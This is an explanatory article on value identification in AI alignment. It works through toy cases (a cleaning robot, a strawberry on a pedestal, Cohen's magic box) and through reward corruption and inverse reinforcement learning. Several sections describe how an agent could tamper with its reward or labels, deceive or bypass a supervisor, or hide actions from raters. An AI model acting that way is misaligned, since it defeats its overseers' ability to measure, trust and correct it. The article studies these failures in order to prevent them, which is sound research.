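# Value identification in AI alignment: how an agent could work out the objective its makers intended

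## What identifying an intended objective means

Value identification is the problem of picking out, for an artificial agent, the outcomes that people intend or value. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act as people want. In *Value identification problem*, a very short entry on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and telling them apart from outcomes that lack value.

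Nobody can give an agent the intended objective directly, so the agent has to infer it from the effects of what people want, such as labels, rewards, instructions, a person's behaviour, or the way someone has arranged a room. Many different objectives would explain these effects equally well.

### A robot, a floor and a camera

Suppose an office buys a cleaning robot. The robot is an agent, meaning a system that takes in sense data and puts out actions. A camera on the ceiling photographs the floor once a minute, and a program searches the picture for litter. The robot receives the picture and a reward, which is 1 if the program finds no litter and 0 if it finds some. Under reinforcement learning, a standard way of training a machine from rewards, the robot tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward over time.

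The staff want a clean floor. That is the intended objective, and it exists whether or not anyone has written it down. The program that turns a picture into a 1 or a 0 is the implemented reward function, and the particular 1 or 0 that the robot receives at a given minute is the observed reward. On an ordinary day a clean floor goes with a 1 and the distinction looks pedantic. Other days are possible, though:

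| What happens | Is the floor clean? | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot vacuums the floor | Yes | 1 |
| The robot vacuums, and the program mistakes a patch of sunlight for litter | Yes | 0 |
| The robot pushes the litter under a rug | No | 1 |
| The robot hangs a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens | No | 1 |

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. An agent with a utility function U predicts what each action a would lead to and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

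EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a. The agent receives a reward from outside, as one more input, whereas it calculates a utility itself for a future it is considering.

An agent's utility function contains information that its beliefs do not. Drawing on David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", Yudkowsky (2015) argues in *The Value Loading Problem* that for any mind that ranks one future above another, there could be a slightly different mind with the ranking reversed. Making the robot better at predicting what will happen in an office therefore does not, by itself, make it prefer a clean one.

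A causal model is a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a rule for how each variable depends on its causes. The robot's situation looks like this:

action → floor → picture → reward

A second arrow goes directly from the action to the picture, because the robot can cover the lens. The state of the floor affects the picture, which in turn affects the reward. The staff care about the state of the floor, but the robot must infer it because it observes only the picture and the reward. This makes the state of the floor a latent variable, a quantity that an agent infers and never observes directly.

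### What a full answer would be

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, asks how long a function would need to be to take in a complete description of the material universe, humans included, and output what is of value. He does not offer this function as a definition, but it shows how ambitious a solution might be. Given the physical facts about an office and the brains of the people in it, the function would return what those people want from their floor and from everything else.

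He also describes a narrower version. Its input is only what an AI could reasonably observe while cooperating with its programmers, or a model of humans it could reasonably build. Its output is one limited task to carry out with few side effects. He wrote in 2017 that nobody had proposed satisfactory pseudocode for either version, even in principle.

The function might be short. Human brains must in some sense already contain all the detail of human values, so a compact rule could conceivably extract it. Yudkowsky treats this as a separate question from the complexity of the values themselves, which he thinks is high.

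### From writing the objective to learning it

Even "a clean floor" is shorthand. The staff also want the robot not to throw away an invoice that slid off a desk, to stay out of meetings, and not to discolour the carpet, but nobody mentions any of this when ordering a robot. The complexity of value thesis is the more general claim that any specification of what people would really want from the future has high algorithmic complexity, so even the shortest program expressing it would be long.

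*The Value Learning Problem* (Nate Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what happens when a specification is incomplete. One example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then build a machine that maximises the emotion recognised. Soares describes the possible results along three dimensions: how many human-shaped objects display happiness, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience falls within a small region of this space, where the objects are people about two metres tall. But the goal covers only the number of objects, which is highest when they are tiny and morally worthless, so a powerful optimiser would produce simple animatronic figures. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

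Patching the goal does not help much, because each patch rules out one method while the machine goes on maximising the same count. If the designers require real humans, the machine can drug those humans. If the designers forbid drugs, it can stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

The example is hypothetical, but Soares also cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the motherboard's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A simulation containing only the features the engineers thought relevant would never have produced this design. The algorithm had no goals in any rich sense, so the result is evidence about search in general. It shows how easily a specification can miss a dimension that matters.

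To reach the stronger conclusion that writing values by hand is "difficult if not impossible", Soares assumes that value is fragile as well as complex, so that getting one dimension wrong (too little respect for freedom, say) could destroy nearly everything worthwhile. He leaves the defence of that premise to other work. A reader who doubts it can still accept that short specifications go wrong, but expect a decent approximation to do tolerably well.

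Programmers had met a similar obstacle before. Nobody can write down by hand a reliable rule for recognising a cat in a video, so they build systems that learn the rule from examples. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed something comparable for objectives. His starting complaint was that reinforcement learning can only define agents that maximise expected reward, which is not what humans are after. He defined "value learners" instead: agents that can learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the outset, provided that the designers specify what counts as evidence about it. In simplified form, the agent scores an action by averaging over the candidate utility functions:

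score(a) = Σ P(U | evidence) × EU(a), with the expected utility computed under each U in turn

Suppose the robot has two candidate objectives. One assigns 1 to a clean floor, the other assigns 1 to a picture of a clean floor, and both assign 0 otherwise. Vacuuming satisfies both objectives 90% of the time. Hanging up the photograph satisfies the picture objective 99% of the time but leaves the floor dirty. If the robot considers the objectives equally probable, it vacuums, because vacuuming has an expected score of 0.9 and the photograph has one of 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.5. Uncertainty helps somewhat here because vacuuming scores well under both objectives. The robot would hang up the photograph instead if it gave the picture objective a probability above about 91%.

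As long as the camera works and the robot has only ever vacuumed, the two candidate objectives agree about every case in the record, so the data leaves their probabilities unchanged. The objective is not identifiable from this kind of data, meaning that no amount of it would settle which candidate is right. The designers don't have to write the objective, but they still have to write the rule that connects evidence to objectives and arrange for evidence that distinguishes the candidates.

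Soares raises the same worry about labelled examples. A training set might rate scenes of happy people highly and scenes of pointless suffering poorly, but contain no animatronic figures rated as worthless, because nobody thought to include them. He suggests that a safe learner would have to notice the dimensions its data don't cover and ask about them, but it would need some sense of which to ask about first. He imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and doesn't ask whether the people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

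People also care about much more than their actions can display, so an AI must predict the rest from a limited sample, as De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He is more hopeful than Soares that this is possible, arguing that human values have a rational structure, which would let a learner infer some of them from others.

### Stating, inferring and pursuing

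Discussions of value learning often run together three tasks that can succeed or fail separately.

Stating the objective means giving a definition that picks out the right outcomes. *What is ambitious value learning?* isolates this task by allowing hopelessly impractical schemes, such as ones that need infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human, as long as the definition would in theory determine what the AI should do. "Whatever the staff would approve if they had inspected every corner and knew how it got that way" might be a fair statement of the robot's objective, but it doesn't give the robot a way to find out what the staff would approve.

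Inferring the objective means getting from the available traces to the right candidate, as the value learner above tries to do.

Pursuing the intended objective means that the inferred objective governs what the agent does. Soares uses contraception to illustrate the gap between understanding an objective and pursuing it. People can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still feel no obligation to comply. A robot could likewise have an accurate model of the staff's wishes and use it only to predict when someone will check the camera. The gap matters for present systems because researchers dispute whether language models that answer questions about human wishes well have solved value identification. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, treat reliably pursuing given goals as a separate challenge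 from specifying good ones, and they place value learning under specification.

The tasks interfere with one another. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) observes that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values, which affect how willing it is to adopt new ones and whether it will try to manipulate the learning process. In an example from Yudkowsky, an agent maximises one utility function if a future signal is 1 and another if it is 2. If the first function is easier to satisfy, the agent has a reason to make the signal 1, regardless of which signal its programmers meant to send. Armstrong reports that the problem can be fully solved for agents that hold probability distributions over utility functions, though he acknowledges that this class may be too restrictive.

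### Goals about pictures and goals about floors

The robot's two candidates illustrate a general distinction between sensory and causal goals. A sensory goal concerns the agent's own input, such as a picture of a clean floor. A causal goal concerns something in the world that causes the input, such as the floor. According to Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, almost nothing people want from an advanced agent would be satisfied just by the agent arranging to receive certain pixels. But when someone tries to show the agent an example, the agent receives it as pixels.

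People's own preferences also depend on more than what they observe. Soares describes an operator who asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine could do so, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. The second course may look better to the operator, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would choose it.

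Arbital poses a toy version of the open problem, which its authors still consider pretty difficult. The challenge is to exhibit an algorithm that meets five conditions:

- (a) it has a causal model of its environment;
- (b) it can learn concepts over any level of that model, sense data included;
- (c) it can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
- (d) it has the potential ability to spoof its own senses or to make fake versions of objects;
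- (e) its behaviour shows that it has learned a goal about a proximal cause of its sense data, because it pursues only that goal even when it could spoof itself instead.

The test needs condition (d) because a robot that cannot reach the lens will clean the floor under either goal, so watching it would not show which goal it has. Condition (b) keeps the sensory goal among the possibilities, so that an algorithm cannot pass simply because its designers left it no way to represent the wrong answer.

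Arbital's *Environmental goals* states much the same puzzle in variables, with an apricot on a plate instead of a clean floor. Latent variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent receives a complex percept S and a reward R, and chooses actions A. In the first phase, the designers restrict the actions to a narrow range. Within that range, the variables E₁ to Eₘ can change, the rest stay at zero, and R equals E₁. Then the range widens. Some of the remaining variables can now take other values, and some of those values make it easier to get reward without an apricot on the plate than with one. An ordinary reinforcement learner would probably produce apricots in the first phase and stop producing them in the second. The designers want an agent that uses its new freedom to get apricots onto plates more effectively. Neither freezing its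 learning after the first phase nor giving it a sensor it can never interfere with counts as a solution.

The same page describes two approaches. One is to identify E₁ as a latent cause while the agent is still passive, then build an agent that keeps optimising E₁ as its powers grow. The other is to add a temporary signal that means "that was a fake way of obtaining the reward", switch it off after several widenings, and hope the agent has learned a general lesson. Yudkowsky thought the second was closer to something researchers could try with existing tools, but he suspected it might only teach the agent to avoid one kind of interference by itself. He would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the cause if a stranger began tampering with the reward button.

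An earlier proposal, *Model-based Utility Functions*, also avoids computing utility directly from the agent's inputs. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its interactions, and then computes utility from the model. The robot would estimate the state of the floor and score that estimate, so it would gain nothing from a photograph it had hung up itself. However, the designers must describe "floor" and "clean" before they know what the learned model will look like, and the agent must then match their description to something in the model.

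The cases are ordered by the kind of evidence the agent has: labeled examples, people's actions, the rewards people design, how they arrange rooms, and the comparisons and grades used to train language models.

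## A strawberry on a pedestal: labels with a long causal history

Suppose a company wants an AI system to do one limited job: get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of its webcam. The system first has to learn what counts as a strawberry on the pedestal, and its makers decide to teach it with examples. Yudkowsky posed this case in 2016, in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, and split the teaching between two people. User1 picks objects, some of them strawberries, and puts them in front of the webcam. User2 presses a button when she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. The system receives the picture and a label, which is positive if User2 pressed the button. After training, the system can make or fetch objects itself, and User2 may continue labelling.

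The office robot's reward came from a program. Here people stand in the middle of the chain that leads to each positive label:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges it to be a strawberry → User2 presses the button

Causes are upstream of their effects, so the farm is upstream of everything else in the chain and the button press is downstream. The makers want the system to aim for a strawberry on the pedestal, but they can only point to it through User2's judgement and hand, which are the "finger" of the title.

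Other concepts would sort the training examples about as well. The positive examples could be the objects that came from strawberry farms, the objects that make User2 think she is looking at a strawberry, or any chain of events that ends with the button going down. Later, the system might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2, or build a small robot that presses the button. Either would produce a positive label without putting a strawberry on the pedestal.

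### Why the labels favour downstream concepts

Supervised learning, the usual way of training a machine on labelled examples, looks for whatever best predicts the labels. Yudkowsky argues that for a system able to understand the whole causal chain behind the labels, the best predictor will be a downstream concept. He imagines User2 slipping on a banana peel and hitting the button while a scarf sits on the pedestal. Strawberries, farms and User2's opinions don't explain that label, but a system that models the button can explain it, because a banana peel on the control room floor makes an accidental press more likely. Such a system can still use upstream information, since strawberries are one of the things that make people press the button.

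Information theory gives the general form. Let S stand for whether there is a strawberry on the pedestal, T for whether User2 thinks there is, and B for whether the button goes down. If S affects B only through T, then

H(B | S) ≥ H(B | T) ≥ H(B | B) = 0

where H(B | X) is the average uncertainty about the button that remains for someone who knows X. User2's misjudgements open the gap between S and T, and her slips open the gap between T and B.

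An invented data set shows how large these gaps can be. Out of 1,000 labels, 10 are wrong. In six cases User1 put out plastic fruit by mistake and User2 took it for real, and in four cases User2's finger slipped. Give each concept an error rate equal to the share of labels it misses, and treat the misses as random. A concept that misses k labels out of n then has a log-likelihood of

k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)

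This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the concept assigns to the whole set of labels, measured in nats. A value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Concept | Labels missed | Fitted error rate | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 10 | 1% | −56.0 |
| User2 thinks there is a strawberry | 4 | 0.4% | −26.1 |
| The button goes down | 0 | 0% | 0 |

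The gap of about 30 nats means odds of roughly ten trillion to one in favor of User2's opinion over the strawberry. A learner could still prefer the strawberry if it favored simple hypotheses strongly enough. One common rule halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Thirty nats is about 43 bits, so under this rule the learner would prefer "User2 thinks there is a strawberry" unless its description is over 43 bits longer than that of the strawberry hypothesis.

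Forty-three bits is about five characters of plain text. Describing human perception from scratch would take vastly more than that, so a system that knows little about people would probably settle on strawberries. But a system that already has a detailed model of people, because its other work requires one, only has to refer to that model, which takes few bits. Yudkowsky worries that the problem may therefore stay hidden during development and appear only after the system has learned how User2 thinks. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the problem worse. At the same error rates, 10,000 labels raise the threshold to about 430 bits and a million raise it to about 43,000, while the descriptions stay the same length.

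Cleaner data would remove this pressure. If User1 never put out plastic fruit and User2 never made a mistake, all three concepts would score 0 and the simplest would be chosen. That would be fine for a system that used only the examples it received.

### What an experiment tells the system

A system that can act can also gather data by running experiments. Suppose it is unsure whether positive labels depend on strawberries or on the button. A good scientist would test a case where the two hypotheses predict different labels, and the system can easily create one by pressing the button while the pedestal is empty. The label is positive, as the button hypothesis predicted.

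Experiments like this provide strong evidence. With the error rates from the table held fixed, that label has a probability of 1% under the strawberry concept and 100% under the button concept. A single press therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 100 in favour of the button concept. This is 6.6 bits, or about as much evidence as 80 of the original labels. If the system had started with a 100-bit preference for strawberries, the 1,000 labels would have removed 81 bits of it and three presses would remove the rest. Testing with plastic fruit has a similar effect, but favours User2's opinion over the strawberry concept.

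The system is right about what makes labels positive, but its experiment doesn't show what the makers want, just as holding a match under a thermometer shows how thermometers work but not what the weather is like. The label carried information about the makers' intentions only while User2 decided when to press.

Adding a supervisor, User3, doesn't obviously help. She could watch for fakes and press an override button to cancel the label, but the system can model her too and look for ways to deceive or bypass her.

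### Keeping the goal on the fruit

Arbital lists several possible remedies, each of which would block some of these failures.

Conservatism means having the system reach its goal through events as similar as possible to the positive examples. If User1 bought every training strawberry at one supermarket, the system goes to the same supermarket and buys the same brand. This excludes the robot that runs to the button, since no training example included such a robot, but it also excludes better methods that nobody would object to. Conservatism also relies on the examples being right. In the invented data set, six of the positive examples are plastic strawberries, and a system that stayed very close to those would buy plastic fruit.

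Another approach is to have the system notice the ambiguity and ask about it. Yudkowsky stresses that it should ask in symbols. It could describe a hypothetical plastic strawberry from several angles and ask whether that would count, which is much safer than making one and seeing whether the button goes down. However, User2's reply is also an event with causes, and a system might learn to care about getting a particular reply. The computer scientist Michael Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, describes a parallel case in which people train a system on statements labelled true or false. The labels might track whether a statement is true, whether a person would judge it true, or whether someone presses the right keys to mark it true. If the system expects no errors, one mistaken label is enough to rule out the first possibility. To avoid mistakes,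 the labellers could stick to statements they understand very well, but then "obvious and familiar" would fit the labels as well as "true" does.

So asking works best while the system cannot influence the answer and has little reason to try. The system also has to ask the right question, which the machine in Soares's example failed to do when it asked about wind patterns.

The remedy most specific to this problem is to limit causal depth. The designers would have the system build a causal model and then look for a simple, direct relation between the objects on the pedestal and the labels. That relation could not pass through the system's model of User2 or the force on the button. The system could still use the whole causal chain, including the banana peels, to predict labels, but it would take its goal from a variable earlier in the chain, whereas ordinary supervised learning combines these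 two jobs. An accurate causal model includes the strawberry on the pedestal, so a goal can refer to it even though it isn't the best predictor of the labels.

Yudkowsky thought current machine learning methods might allow a first attempt at this. His main doubt was that the system could learn the forbidden concept in another form. A system allowed to use only physical properties of the object on the pedestal could still learn an enormously complicated property that amounts to "has the shape, colour and gloss that would convince User2". That is formally a fact about the object, but it contains a model of User2, and a plastic strawberry has the property.

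He suggests some ways to prevent this. An algorithm might detect when an upstream variable starts to contain information that belongs downstream, or it might put everything it learns about User2 in one place in the model. The designers could also freeze the complexity of the strawberry concept once the system has learned it well enough. Someone would have to judge when to freeze it, though, and too low a limit would leave the system with a crude idea of strawberries.

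Researchers could test such ideas by adding a simulated User2 to the toy problem of an agent that can spoof its own senses. User2 would make systematic mistakes, and her behaviour would show new regularities in the test phase.

### Distant and near causes of reward

The strawberry argument is an informal argument about labels. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, using an idealised agent that receives observations about its goal. The paper concludes that the agent can "never disambiguate the message from the referent".

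Their main example assumes away the difficulty of measuring what people value. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as a reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses such an agent would form. The distal model is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model is that it equals the number the camera records. As in the strawberry case with clean labels, both fit every past reward perfectly as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

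The agent can test the two models by holding up a piece of paper with a different number on it. It receives the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model, because every number the agent receives comes through the camera. From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. It can always make this slightly more certain by using more energy to protect the camera from asteroids and interfering humans. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that this would put people in competition with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

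The argument depends on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its environment works, including where rewards come from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so weighs what it could learn from a test against what the test costs.
- It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
- A test that separates the two models is possible and cheap.
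- If nobody can give theoretical grounds for ruling something out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do it. Here that means taking control of its own reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

The last two turn a preference for the camera's number into a danger for people. For value identification, the others matter more, and a small calculation shows how they work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honestly improving the world and could earn 1 per step with the paper if the proximal model is right. A test costs it one reward of at most 1. If p is the probability it gives the proximal model and T is the number of remaining steps it cares about, then testing pays when

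p × 0.4 × T > 1

If p is 0.5, the test is worthwhile for any agent that cares about more than five steps. If p is one in a billion, the agent would need to care about more than 2.5 billion steps, which is nearly 5,000 years at one reward a minute. The argument can fail if the agent starts out nearly certain of the distal model or cares only about the near future.

Cohen accepts that both can happen. A chess program that has only observed chess positions would have a huge bias towards "reward comes from winning at chess". The alternative is that a computer on some planet simulates the game and a memory cell records the result, which takes far longer to describe. He doubts that this bias would protect an agent working in the real world, because such an agent would need a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway. His essay gives deliberately optimistic odds for extremely advanced agents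 whose developers take no special precautions. He puts a 25% chance on the bias assumption failing for at least 35% of these agents, and a 3% chance on it failing for at least 90%. These are personal judgements, and someone who expected training to produce strong biases towards ordinary objects would choose quite different numbers.

One of the interviewers suggested that the designers could create such a bias on purpose by holding up paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the message would have to arrive as another signal, perhaps from a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits. Many such moves might eventually make the model too complicated for the agent ever to consider. Cohen said he would like people to investigate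 this.

An agent can also lose the ability to run the test. Cohen considers an agent that stops seeing its rewards and knows it. It can no longer learn which model is right, so it maximises a weighted average of the two. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, but would also use vast resources to improve the world. This may be much better for people than an agent that cares only about the camera, but the agent also loses the chance to correct other mistakes about its goal. Cohen has separately designed an agent that assumes the worst among the plausible models of its environment. That agent avoids novel actions, so it violates the assumption about rational testing.

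### Whether agents pursue reward at all

Another objection is that trained agents need not treat reward as their goal. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish would build routines for recognising rubbish, seeking it and putting it away. The robot need not care about reward, and might not have a concept of it, so an experiment with a piece of paper would be irrelevant to it.

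Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. For example, an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, can't do well unless it uses the early rounds of each game to work out what produces points and the later rounds to get them. He thinks an agent that learns this strategy will consider using it elsewhere and will find that it works.

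This seems to me to establish less than he needs.

A player can study a scoring system closely in order to win and still have no interest in points gained by cheating. Training would have to weed out such players, and it can do that only through cases where cheating raises the score. Cohen expects those cases to come up. Evolution could select only on lives that people had lived, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also generate imaginary situations and train on those. Experiments on language models now test how far real training does this.

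In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font-Reaulx argues that reward informs the agent but is not what the agent's goal is about. He treats reward as evidence about a fixed, hidden value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about an object's distance. An agent that manufactures its own reward has created misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. It can discount that evidence once it knows the source, but it still needs a way to learn the source.

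### When any reward might be corrupt

A mathematical result makes that difficulty precise. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. They add a corruption function C, which can change the reward on its way to the agent:

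observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

The true reward is what the intended objective would assign to state s. C may leave it unchanged in most states, but turns a 0 into a 1 in the state where the agent is holding down User2's button. The measure of performance is regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best possible policy would in the same environment.

Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Whatever the agent does, its worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, where each state's true reward is 1 − r instead of r and the corruption function compensates so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it collects total true reward G over t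 steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m, so the agent's regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the environment with the largest possible M − m gives the theorem.

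Everitt and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. Their next result is a bigger problem for the view of reward as evidence. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. Even under these assumptions, they construct a set of environments in which both agents have almost the worst possible regret. With 100 states that might be corrupt and only two that are, the average loss can approach 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1.

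The evidence-using agent fails because, after exploring, it still settles on whichever state looks best. Some other environment in the set would have produced identical observations, but has corruption in that state and its best reward elsewhere. This is a worst-case result, so an agent with accurate prior beliefs about where corruption occurs could do well on average. Without such beliefs, an agent that knows illusions exist still can't tell which of its observations are illusions.

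### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If holding down the button produces a reward of 1, the agent has no other source to check that reward against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For instance, while User2 still controls the button, the system could ask her how she would rate a scene in which the system was holding the button down.

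They illustrate the difference with two states, at most one of them corrupt, and rewards of 0 or 1. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), because either observation, but not both, might be false. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives a report of both rewards in each state. If both reports are (0, 1), those must be the true rewards, because both reports could be false only if both states were corrupt.

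More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state. It can learn the true reward of each state if it can observe that state either from one known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case it takes a majority vote, since at most q of the reports can be false. With three corrupt states, seven observing states are enough. The average regret of the agent that uses reward as evidence then falls to zero over time. The authors think that careful evaluations by a supervisor in a secure laboratory could meet the condition, as could stories that describe many kinds of situation. Watching a supervisor's actions provides weaker evidence, because those actions mostly reveal the value of states near the supervisor.

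The guarantee covers corruption that depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, but not a mistake that people make from every viewpoint. Suppose three people independently label each scene in the invented strawberry data and the majority decides. The four slips almost disappear, but the six plastic strawberries remain because they fool everybody. The strawberry concept now misses six labels and "people think it is a strawberry" misses none, so the gap between them grows from 43 bits to 53. Cutting each fruit open instead removes the six plastic cases and leaves the four slips, and the two concepts then fit equally well. An extra check helps most when it can catch errors that the existing labellers share.

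Where richer feedback is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold instead of choosing the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the environment is easy in the sense described above, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06. A strawberry-fetching system would list many ways to get a positive label and choose one at random. This is reassuring only if most of those ways involve strawberries, and an inventive system might find a great many that don't.

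Cohen is sceptical that richer feedback solves the problem for very capable agents. He considers a form of decoupled feedback in which people rate hypothetical histories of an agent's actions and observations. A history might include a program that secretly launches other agents while everything the first agent observes looks normal. The person rating it couldn't tell and would give it a good score. The agent would then learn which histories look good to someone who sees only its actions and observations. People can settle a dispute about a strawberry by cutting it open, but nobody yet has an equivalent check for a plan too complicated to understand.

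## Watching a person act: inverse reinforcement learning

User2 pressed her button to send the system a message, so a system that could reach the button could forge the message. People also leave evidence of what they want while going about their own business, such as walking to a café every morning, whether or not a machine is watching. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover a person's objective from actions like these by looking for a reward function that would explain them. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and looking for good behaviour.

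Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first formal statement of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the simplest version, the learner knows the person's policy (what she does in every state) and the environment's dynamics (where each action leads). It assumes that her policy is optimal and looks for rewards that would make it so.

Suppose an office worker, Ana, wants a coffee. At her desk (state A) she can drink the office's instant coffee ("direct"), which is worth 0.5 to her, or walk to a café ("go"), which is worth 0 in itself. At the café (state B) she buys a good coffee ("finish"), which is worth 1. Her discount factor γ is 0.9, meaning that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Walking is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in total, more than the 0.5 from instant coffee, so she walks.

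A learner watching her has three unknown rewards: g for going, f for finishing and d for the direct option. If Ana is acting optimally, they must satisfy

g + 0.9f ≥ d

The true rewards satisfy this, but so does a reward of zero for everything, since 0 ≥ 0. The same happens in every environment. A person's behaviour is optimal if, in each state, their action scores at least as well as any alternative, counting the discounted rewards that follow. With zero reward, every score is 0, so any behaviour is optimal.

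Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives by the widest margin, which can be found efficiently by linear programming. If the café rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin comes from g = 1, f = 1 and d = −1. This rules out the zero reward, but it implies that Ana loves walking and hates instant coffee, and she has shown neither.

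### What inconsistent choices reveal

Real people don't choose the same thing every time, and their inconsistency is informative. Any IRL method needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's wants produce her actions. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't, and slip more often when the options are close:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

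Here Q(s, a) is the score of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 5, Ana walks to the café on 88% of mornings. A learner that knows β can work back from the 88% to the gap between the two scores:

g + 0.9f − d = 0.4

The zero reward fails this test. But the learner still has only one equation for three unknowns, so many rewards besides the true one also satisfy that equation.

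Potential shaping generates them. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the café have a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Go" (walk to the café) | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| "Finish" (buy the good coffee) | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
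| "Direct" (drink instant coffee) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Walking now scores 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before, so Ana behaves the same under both rewards. Yet the shaped reward describes a woman who loves the walk and hates the coffee. Shaping preserves behaviour like this in any environment. A plan gains potential when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves, so over the whole plan only −Φ of the starting state is left. The scores of all plans from that state shift by this same amount, so their order doesn't change.

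*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much ambiguity of this kind remains with several types of data, and shows that it often persists even when the data is unlimited. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrows it to a set of candidates. For Boltzmann-rational behaviour, the candidates differ by potential shaping and by one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. In the café example, the two free numbers are the potentials of the desk and the café. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves even more ambiguity, because it supplies only the inequality.

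### When the café closes

This ambiguity does no harm as long as Ana's surroundings stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves, for a close relative of the Boltzmann model, that any reward which fits the behaviour also gives the right difference in value between any two policies, provided the dynamics and the discount factor don't change. The reward need not resemble the person's motives. For example, the logarithm of how often she takes each action always fits, and for Ana it is about −0.13 for walking, −2.13 for instant coffee and 0 for buying the good one.

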